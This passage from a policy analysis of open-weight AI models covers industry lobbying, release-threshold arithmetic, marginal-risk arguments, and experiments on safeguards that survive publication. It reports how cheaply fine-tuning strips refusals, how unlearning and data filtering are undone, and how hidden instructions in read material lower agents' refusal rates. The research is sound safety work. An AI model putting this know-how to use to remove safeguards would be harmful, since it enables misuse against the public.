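Governments may also treat open models more lightly because they want more of them. On 24 July 2026, Microsoft, Meta, the chip maker Nvidia and other companies published a letter asking US policymakers to support open models. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

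According to the letter, open-weight models increase competition because start-ups, universities and established firms can build on them without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Developers, cloud companies and chip makers then have to compete for their business. Customers can also run and adapt the models themselves, so they don't depend on a single supplier.

The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers already use. They add that closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they reject prohibition, and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund computing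 power and shared training data.

Many signatories would profit from these policies. ComplexDiscovery points out that Nvidia sells the hardware people use to run downloaded models, that Meta and Mistral publish weights, and that the venture capital firms fund start-ups that can't afford closed frontier models. Inference hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI also signed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

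That changed over the weekend, when OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they offer mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had joined by 3 August. Their support suggests that the letter was more than an attack on closed developers by their rivals, though the letter did not commit anyone to publish a model.

Anthropic did not sign, but it also has commercial interests, since it sells closed models. ComplexDiscovery reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei accepted that open weights increase access, competition and customers' control, but did not accept that they reliably help defenders more than attackers. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action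 against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused the company in its headline of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Limits on chips and distillation would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors, but the proposed tests would also apply to Anthropic.

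Both sides therefore accept the competition argument and disagree mainly about security. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model after its breach, which shows that defenders can need a model without a closed provider's restrictions, but not that they gain more than attackers from the same release. A closed developer can also give selected defenders special access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, although smaller organisations may not be selected.

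Competition with China was part of the letter's background, though the letter does not name the country. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 eight days before the letter, and Tom's Hardware noted that the letter came four days after reports of a renewed push in Washington to ban Chinese models. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories presented open weights as a way to maintain American technological leadership. ComplexDiscovery reports that nearly 200 start-ups with a somewhat different aim asked President Trump on 22 July not to block American access to the Chinese models, because a ban would raise their costs.

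Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if the United States banned open weights, other countries would go on using Chinese models and Washington would have less influence over their safety. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and closed American models cannot replace them because many users want a cheap model that they can modify. Hedlin also thinks the American and Chinese governments could agree on safety standards more easily if both had frontier open models to regulate.

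This kind of support need not weaken testing. Hedlin proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars to pay for American open-weight models that meet set performance and safety criteria. The industry letter also supports rigorous evaluation, but it would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits hosted models better, because a host can correct its model after the first serious incident. By the time published weights are shown to cause harm, thousands of people may already have copies.

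Open weights have supporters besides companies with something to sell. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* defends them as a tool activists can use against authoritarian governments. Activists would have good reason to avoid a service that records their questions or that a government can switch off.

Deliberate support predicts exemptions and subsidies written specifically for open models, including exemptions from duties that their developers could easily perform.

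### Which rules each explanation fits

| Rule or gap | Enforcement cost | Control and fairness | Protection of publication | Support for openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to withdraw private copies | Strong fit | Strong fit | Weak fit | Partial fit |
| Monitoring duties for inference hosts | Strong fit | Strong fit | No fit | No fit |
| US export exclusion for published software | Fits after publication | Fits after publication | Strong fit | Partial fit |
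| EU paperwork exemption for smaller open models | No fit | No fit | No fit | Partial fit |
| Reported exemption from voluntary US testing | No fit | No fit | No fit | Strong fit |

A theory can fit the law without being the lawmakers' reason for it. The European Commission justifies its paperwork exemption for open models by citing their transparency, and the White House's motive is uncertain.

Enforcement cost explains well why the law rarely requires anyone to withdraw private copies. Authorities would have to find every copy and could never be sure they had succeeded. Enforcement cost does not explain why open-weight models would be exempt from testing before release. At that point, one developer holds one set of files, and testing the model costs about as much whether the developer will sell access to it or give it away. Enforcing a testing duty may even be cheaper for an open release,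 because a regulator has to check only one decision rather than years of operation.

The best reply is that finding the developer is only one of the difficulties. Kraakman's third condition requires a gatekeeper to stop misconduct whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. If American developers had to test their open models and withhold the dangerous ones, an attacker could download Kimi K3 instead. The United States would pay for the tests and lose some useful models without preventing many attacks. A strict rule might also move open development to countries with looser rules.

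This reply is a form of the marginal-risk argument, and it is reasonable for a model that is no more dangerous than those already available. But it applies equally to hosted models, because an attacker whom OpenAI refuses can also download Kimi K3. It therefore cannot justify testing hosted models while exempting open ones. Officials may also not know whether an open model is more dangerous than existing ones until somebody has tested it.

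## Decision models of evidence, reversibility and developers' choices

How reliable a safety test must be depends on the consequences of a wrong result, and a mistaken open release cannot be undone. Economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s, mostly those involving land and pollution. Their work supports requiring stronger evidence before an open release, though the case is weaker when a similar model will soon appear anyway. A similar calculation shows how rules that burden only hosted services could lead a developer to release a model's weights instead of hosting it.

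### Option value

Two papers from 1974 concluded that people who ignore the chance of learning more will make irreversible choices too readily. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered whether to develop natural land, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, point out that this is true even of people who do not mind risk, because waiting lets them act on what they learn.

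OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with a forest that its owner can clear for farming now or later. Preserving the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable and 60 if it does not. Clearing it after waiting one period is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, because the owner can find out whether the forest is valuable before deciding whether to clear it. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which ignores the option to wait, would approve clearing the forest at once if that were worth more than 190. With that option included, clearing at once has to be worth more than 230.

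Publishing weights is like clearing the forest, and hosting the model first is like waiting. The original results cover all-or-nothing choices, and publication is roughly that kind of choice. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the effect also holds for most choices of degree, and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

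The comparison has limits. The OECD notes that delay has no benefit if the missing knowledge cannot be obtained, and a month of hosting may reveal little about what attackers could do with the weights. Fisher and Hanemann assume that new information arrives whatever the decision-maker does. But publishing a model's weights produces information, because outside researchers can then study them.

Waiting can also cause permanent losses. Fisher and Hanemann's own example is pollution, where the irreversible mistake is to do nothing. A hospital cannot undo a cyberattack that it suffered because it lacked a good defensive model. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs only one way. One therefore has to estimate how large the losses are and how long they last, rather than just label one choice irreversible.

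Option value may also be small. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than properly valuing the forests' ordinary benefits.

### A threshold for release

Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, B the benefit of releasing it if it is safe, and L the net loss if it is dangerous. Count withholding the model as zero. The expected value of release is then (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive when B is greater than p(B + L), so the developer should release the model if

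p < B / (B + L).

Doctors use the same arithmetic when they are unsure whether a patient is ill. *The threshold model revisited* credits it to Pauker and Kassirer. According to *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, treating and not treating are equally good when the chance of disease is 1/(1 + benefit/harm). If a treatment helps a sick patient nine times as much as it hurts a healthy one, the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of being ill is above 10 percent.

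In an example with illustrative numbers, a model does harm worth 100 a month if it is dangerous. If the developer hosts the model, the developer notices the harm and withdraws the model after one month, so the total harm, L, is 100. If the developer publishes the weights, the harm continues for 24 months, until better defences make the model harmless, so L is 2,400. A safe model brings a benefit of 60 if hosted and 90 if open, because people can adapt an open model and run it privately.

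The threshold for hosting is 60/160, or 37.5 percent. For open release it is 90/2,490, or 3.6 percent. The benefit of open release is 50 percent larger, but its possible loss is 24 times as large.

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before any testing. The developer can host it without a test, but should not publish the weights unless a test brings that chance below 3.6 percent. Imagine 1,000 such models and a test that clears 90 percent of the safe ones. Of the 900 safe models, 810 pass. If the test misses 30 percent of the 100 dangerous models, 30 of them also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 30 in 840 chance of being dangerous, just under 3.6 percent. If the test misses half of the dangerous models, the chance is 5.8 percent, which is too high to publish the weights.

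Even a miss rate of no more than 30 percent is hard to demonstrate. Evaluators could be about 95 percent confident of it if their test caught all nine of nine models they already knew to be dangerous, but they would also have to assume that the new model resembled those nine.

So far the alternative to publishing has been to withhold the model altogether, but a developer that can host it should compare publishing with hosting. Publishing then adds a benefit of 30 if the model is safe and a loss of 2,300 if it is dangerous, so the threshold probability of danger falls to about 1.3 percent. To meet that threshold, the test could miss only about 11 percent of dangerous models.

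The developer could also host the model for a month and publish it only if it proves safe. If a month is long enough to find out, and benefits arrive evenly over the 24 months, this plan is worth about 70. Permanent hosting is worth 44, so the option value is about 26. But the plan is worth much less if the danger appears only after someone removes the safeguards, because a month of hosting might not reveal it.

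Supporters of open models could fairly object that a benefit of 90 is too low. At a 10 percent chance of danger, an untested open release would break even if its benefit were about 267 and would beat hosting at about 316. Someone who thinks open models bring several times the benefit of hosted ones can accept the formula and still favour publication.

### When a similar model will appear anyway

The figure of 24 months of harm also holds only if nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. If another developer will do so in six months, attackers will have that ability from then on whatever the first developer does. Publication then adds only six months of harm, so L falls to 600 and the threshold rises to 13 percent. At a 10 percent chance of danger, publishing without a test is therefore better than withholding.

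This puts numbers on the marginal-risk argument, which a policy brief led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University made prominent in December 2023. According to ComplexDiscovery, Bommasani and his colleagues found the evidence of added danger limited compared with the alarm in policy debates, and preferred capability thresholds and controls further downstream to blanket restrictions.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for answering the question. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists the method's six steps. An evaluator first names a specific threat, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The evaluator then presents evidence of the risk that publication would add, assesses how hard it would be to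 defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. The argument can show that a particular release adds little risk, but it offers little general reassurance because the risk is unknown where research is missing.

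### The NTIA report of 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), part of the US Commerce Department, applied similar reasoning in a report of 30 July 2024. It recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict those then available. NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It thought a ban would make that evidence harder to gather, because researchers and regulators learn from models they can examine.

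NTIA warned that the harms of open models are difficult to undo and that restrictions work best before any open model has a given ability. It therefore wanted officials to monitor what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Officials would treat the closed models as early warnings, set thresholds for specific risks, and consider acting when a model crossed one. NTIA admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to do this well.

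The release formula and NTIA's position lead to different decisions when evidence is missing. Under the formula, a model with an untested 10 percent chance of danger stays unpublished in the 24-month case. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before the government restricted anything. That was reasonable if the open models of 2024 could do little damage, but it is harder to defend for those of 2026. The runway has also become short. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for cyber abilities, so the six-month case is realistic.

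### Replies to the marginal-risk argument

One reply is that the benefit shrinks along with the harm, because if an equal open model will appear in six months, users will soon get most of the same benefits from it. Counting only six months of benefit reduces B from 90 to 22.5, and the threshold falls back to 3.6 percent. Some benefits would last longer, such as having a second supplier or a model from a more trusted country, so the right figure probably lies between 3.6 and 13 percent.

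| Release | Benefit if safe | Loss if dangerous | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Expected value at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 60 | 100 | 37.5% | 44 |
| Open, 24 months of harm | 90 | 2,400 | 3.6% | −159 |
| Open, equal model after six months | 90 | 600 | 13.0% | 21 |
| Open, equal model after six months, with only six months of benefit | 22.5 | 600 | 3.6% | −40 |

Even with the full benefit, the open release is worth 21 in the six-month case, while hosting is worth 44. The argument may justify publishing a model the developer would otherwise withhold, but in this example it does not justify publishing one the developer could host.

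The rival's expected release may also depend on the developer's own decision. Two companies could each publish because each expects the other to publish in six months. Each would count a loss of 600, although they might have avoided the full 2,400 if both had held back. This matters less when the rival has already announced a date, as Moonshot had with Kimi K3.

Bengio and colleagues raised the related problem of cumulative risk. Suppose developers publish 20 models in turn, each slightly stronger than the last, and each adds 5 a month to the harm. Each model then adds a loss of 120 over 24 months. With a benefit of 90, its threshold is 43 percent, so every model passes easily, even though the harm reaches 100 a month by the last release.

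The mistake is again to count each model's whole benefit but only its added harm. If each model also adds only a twentieth of the benefit, or 4.5, its threshold is 3.6 percent. Even this correction fails if harm grows in jumps. A small improvement might let a model finish an attack that earlier ones could only begin, and an evaluator who expected another small increase in harm would miss the jump.

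Gomes (2026) argues for openness in *The Open-Weight Paradox* on the grounds that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, users may turn to foreign providers or unofficial copies that are harder to monitor. The restriction would then prevent less harm than L implies. Gomes's evidence mostly concerns chip smuggling and employees who use forbidden AI tools. It shows that people get round restrictions, but not how many would do so if a developer withheld a particular model.

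### Who gains from publication

Some people will get an equivalent to a withheld model sooner than others, which a single date for its arrival does not show. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference. A state agency or criminal group may steal weights, buy access through an intermediary or train a copy on a hosted model's answers, while small organisations that defend their own systems often cannot. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model delays the defenders more.

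In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated attacker takes about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and a defender takes about 1.43 years. The chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still lack a substitute, so immediate publication would have helped a larger share of defenders.

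However, publication would help casual attackers most, because they have almost no other way to get such a model. Commey therefore does not treat the defenders' gain as proof that publication is better. Publication can narrow the gap between strong and weak actors while increasing the total amount of dangerous ability.

Commey compares four options: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. With the baseline numbers, early access for defenders does slightly better than open weights with default safeguards, permanent control does clearly worse than both, and open weights with almost no safeguards do worst. Safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because many casual users will not.

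Safeguarded open weights are best in 43.6 percent of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, control in 18.3 percent and minimal safeguards in 6.8 percent. Commey chose the ranges of assumptions to illustrate competing effects, so these percentages are not probabilities. With wider ranges, control is best almost as often as safeguarded open weights (32.3 against 33.4 percent). Control does best when casual misuse is severe and attackers find substitutes slowly. Nobody has yet measured how fast attackers or defenders find substitutes.

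If a hostile state already has an equal model, withholding another one does not weaken that state but may deprive defenders of a tool. Commey finds that withholding is then justified only if the casual misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders and other users lose. The marginal-risk argument is most persuasive in this case, but the case covers only attackers that already have an equal model.

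Early access helps only if defenders use it in time. In Commey's model, the chance that a typical defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before publication is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T)),

where μ is the defender's speed, λ the attacker's, and T the length of the window in years. With the baseline speeds, a one-year window gives a 70 percent chance. A two-week window, like the one Z.ai used for GLM-5.3, gives about 9 percent. The partners that Z.ai chose may have worked much faster than Commey's typical defender, but the calculation supports Cornelißen's doubts about what so short a delay could achieve.

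Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of early access with a different method in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In their game, an AI laboratory decides when an attacker and a defender each get a new model, and the two then race to exploit or patch software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. If both get the model at once, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete, so giving the defender the model first creates a useful lead. Landolt and colleagues had a panel of language models estimate each side's abilities, so their numbers are less reliable than their reasoning about the order of access.

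A laboratory can give defenders early access only while it still controls the weights. This is a practical reason to host a model first, even if the laboratory eventually aims to publish the weights.

### What a developer would choose

These calculations concern what is best for society, but developers also consider their own income. Suppose the developer in the example would earn 50 from hosting the model and 40 from publishing it. Without regulation, it hosts the model. If a new rule costs hosted providers more than 10 and does not affect open releases, publishing becomes more profitable.

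With a 10 percent chance of danger and no test, this switch reduces the expected value to society from 44 to −159. If an equal open model would appear within six months anyway, the value falls only to 21. The net harm from a rule meant to make hosted models safer could therefore be large or small, depending largely on what other developers are about to release.

The developer ignores most of this loss because other people bear it. Expected harm is 10 from hosting and 240 from publishing. If the developer had to pay for a tenth of the harm, publishing would add 23 more to its costs than hosting would, and the rule would have to cost hosted providers more than 33 before publishing became more profitable. Lawmakers could also require the same test for both kinds of release. If the test cost 15 in either case, hosting would remain more profitable, at 35 against 25.

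Private incentives can also make a developer too restrictive. Commey notes that hosting brings a company subscriptions, usage data and dependent customers whether or not it makes anyone safer. Such a company may keep a model closed even when society would gain from its publication. Other companies may publish too much because an open model attracts users or undercuts a competitor, while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

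Real choices are also less clear-cut than the example. Z.ai and Moonshot publish weights and sell hosted access, so they would have to close their own services to escape the rules for hosted providers. Kimi K3's licence also requires a separate agreement for high-revenue companies that resell access to the model, which lets Moonshot earn something from other hosts.

The gap between hosted and open income is probably much larger than 10 for the strongest models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that observers think laboratories became more secretive as their models became economically useful. But it finds signs that open models compete with closed ones on price and ability, which could narrow the gap.

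### A game about openness rules

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study a developer's choice in more detail in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. One player, the generalist, has built a general-purpose model that the other, the specialist, can adapt for a particular use, such as law or medicine. Before the players act, a regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source and what penalty applies to less open ones. The penalty represents the cost of duties from which open models are exempt, as under the EU's AI Act.

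The game then has three steps:

1. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model, on a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open).
3. The specialist decides whether to adopt the model and how much to improve it.

Openness makes the model cheaper for the specialist to improve, and a better product earns more revenue. Openness also moves the cost of running the model from the generalist to the specialist. The generalist gives up income from selling access and pays to document and release the model, but gains some reputation.

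Qiu and colleagues calculate the penalty at which the generalist is indifferent between staying closed and meeting the openness standard as

θ × [(δ − ε − c)a₁ + a₀].

Here θ is the required openness, δ the generalist's share of the revenue, ε its reputational gain from openness and c the cost of running the model. The model's performance is a₀ before the specialist's improvements and a₁ after them. If the penalty is below the tipping point, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays it. The tipping point rises with the required openness and, other things being equal, with the model's performance.

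This formula treats the final product as equally good either way, so it can overstate the penalty needed. In one of the paper's examples, the model starts with a performance of 0.1, and without regulation the generalist keeps it almost completely closed. A penalty of 0.05 is enough to make the generalist comply with a required openness of 0.6, although the formula gives about 0.2. Because the specialist can now improve a weak model, performance rises from 0.10 to 0.27, the generalist's payoff from 0.048 to 0.058 and the specialist's from 0.048 to 0.109.

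The results are less favourable for a strong model, which earns well without outside improvements. Requiring its developer to open it shifts income from the developer to the specialist. If the regulator requires a high degree of openness but sets the penalty too low, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, leaving both companies worse off. If both the standard and the penalty are very high, the developer may decide not to release the model.

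This suggests that lighter rules for open models would influence developers of weaker models first. A company with a leading hosted model would probably accept considerable costs before giving its weights away. The safety risk would be greatest with a developer whose model is capable but earns little from hosting, perhaps because a stronger competitor has taken most of the customers.

Qiu and colleagues leave out harm from misuse and generally treat more openness as an improvement. They also include only two companies, whereas a real developer may publish to weaken a rival or because its competitors have done so. Their single scale of openness combines documentation, licences and access to weights, although only access to the weights makes a release impossible to withdraw.

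They compare their results with actual models and find that stronger ones tend to be more closed. That pattern fits their game even without regulation, so it is not evidence that a rule changed anyone's decision. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Commey documents a case in which a developer published weights to avoid rules on hosted services. The American and Chinese events of 2026 do not include a clear case either. After the order against Fable 5, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and resumed hosting the model. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under China's export notice and still published their models.

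## Experiments on which safeguards survive publication

Requiring stronger evidence for open releases is useful only if developers can provide it. Researchers have tested which safeguards still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, and how well evaluators can predict what others could make the model do.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts monitoring, account bans and filters outside the model as permanently lost once the weights are public. Those losses need no experiment, so the experiments concern safeguards inside the weights, such as a model's training to refuse harmful requests or gaps that the developer deliberately left in its knowledge.

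### Refusals after further training

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that a little fine-tuning could undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. They tested Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Gomes reports that ten examples written for the purpose were enough, and that the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. Harmless training data could also weaken refusals, as Tse and colleagues point out, so a company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions might accidentally damage the model's safeguards.

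Gomes argues that restricting open weights therefore does not address the main weakness, since hosted models share it. Hosted models do share it if customers can fine-tune them, but the host keeps some control. The customised model still runs on the host's servers, and the host can inspect the training data, test the model and stop offering fine-tuning. These checks are imperfect, and Casper and colleagues note that hosts still cannot reliably detect harmful training data that customers have disguised.

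Refusals are still easy to remove from models newer than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers have since developed training methods meant to make safeguards last, including "unlearning", which tries to make a trained model forget dangerous material. The developers of these methods often report that they withstand thousands of hostile training examples. But Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attacked the methods, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps (updates of the weights). The longer-lasting methods tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

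The bigger change since 2023 is in what a model can do once it stops refusing. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest closed models of four months earlier. Safeguards barely hindered the tests of recent open models, but they do stop some requests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, tested several models as agents on 194 openly malicious tasks. GLM-5.2 fully refused 71.6 percent of them and Kimi K3 69.6 percent. When the malicious instruction was hidden in material the model read during a task, the rates fell to 22.5 and 15 percent.

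### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open models have usually tested safety by counting how often the model refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this covers only the model as released, which attackers can change. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, the researchers made dangerous versions of it and kept them private.

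OpenAI researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve gpt-oss but could not train a similar model from scratch. Using the company's own training system, they made a version that refused almost nothing. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

For biology, OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss's results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's hosted model o3. They used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. For hacking, they compared gpt-oss only with the ordinary o3, which rarely refused those tasks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating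 a known biological threat.

Refusal counts can be misleading, as one biology test shows. The test consisted of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20 percent. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored higher than the experts, though it still did worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

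The altered version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Training for hacking achieved much less. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or misusing tools, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

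OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from these results that even the altered versions did not reach High capability in biology or hacking. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publication might add a small amount of biological risk, and say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

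OpenAI in effect held its open model, gpt-oss, to a stricter standard than its hosted one. In July 2025 it had launched ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that it treated as High capability in biology but could monitor and correct. The evidence for releasing gpt-oss was that the model stayed below High even after an expert team tried to make it dangerous.

OpenAI had an interest in the study's result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple tools and small training datasets. They also did not restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. A determined attacker might therefore get more out of the model than they did. But they did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so gpt-oss may have added less to existing risks than the comparison suggests.

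Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for the most-downloaded 2025 model, up to October, from each of ten leading developers. Only OpenAI reported testing deliberately altered versions, though others may have done so without reporting it. Experts have since moved towards requiring such tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as essential to a worst-case assessment of an open model, and Tse and colleagues call them a necessary step before release.

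### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so removing the refusals exposes it. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without biology material that could help with weapons.

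O'Brien and colleagues first used a keyword search to flag suspicious documents, less than a tenth of the total. Their strictest filter removed all of them. A milder one used a small AI classifier to restore some harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with questions related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. They left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

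The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid the other safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

However, a filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it a scientific abstract containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes harmful subjects, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. The models were small and less capable than others of their size, so the results may not apply to a model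 like Kimi K3.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker with suitable data could undo the safeguard for less than $100 in computing costs. The data may cost far more, since the collection that supplied O'Brien and colleagues' biology texts and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

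Leaving data out of training offers little protection when that data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to predict the structure and behaviour of proteins, leaving out proteins from viruses. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Further training on the missing proteins, most of which are in public databases, restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. The tests measured scientific prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

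A newer method may make the knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of a subject throughout training. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. In a 1-billion-parameter model, restoring performance on medical text took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone. If the same 20-fold increase applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, which nobody has tested, the computing needed to restore the knowledge would still cost less than $2,000.

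The effect of filtering also depends on how thorough it is. OpenAI roughly halved several sources of biology data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

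Hacking may be the hardest case because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate the offensive skills from the defensive ones. Z.ai, by contrast, specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios. Removing that ability would make the model safer to publish but also less useful to defenders, who wanted it largely for that purpose.

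Filtering can be more useful in a hosted model than in an open-weight one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could offer a model without dangerous knowledge and give it access to sensitive documents only when it is working for trusted users. No host controls what a private copy can read, so anyone who has the documents can supply them.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what governments can learn about a model before its developer publishes the weights. The British and American institutes released the assessment on 23 July, when Kimi K3 was available only as a hosted model. Moonshot published the weights four days later.

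One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome to measure how far a model could get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model for hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The leading models achieved this on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

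A second test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The evaluators gave each model initial access to the network. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean the model could break into a well-protected company.

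Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so publishing the model removed little of the protection that refusals can provide, at least against hacking. Losing Moonshot's control over how people used the model mattered more. The US models were more capable, but UK AISI and CAISI tested them with safeguards off, while the public versions had safeguards on.

The assessment provided useful evidence of marginal risk by showing that publication would make a more capable hacking model freely available. But it was not a worst-case test like OpenAI's. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they did not report testing a version with extra training in hacking. UK AISI planned fuller tests once the weights were public, when the results could help defenders prepare but could no longer affect the release.

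### What tests cannot yet establish

A test shows what evaluators got from a model, and someone else may later get more. Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems with open models, several of which concern this gap. Most studies examine only fine-tuning, although people can also merge models, compress them or alter them in other ways. A safeguard that withstands one kind of change may fail against another, and testing every combination would take too much computing. There is no standard set of tests, and results can depend heavily on the settings evaluators choose.

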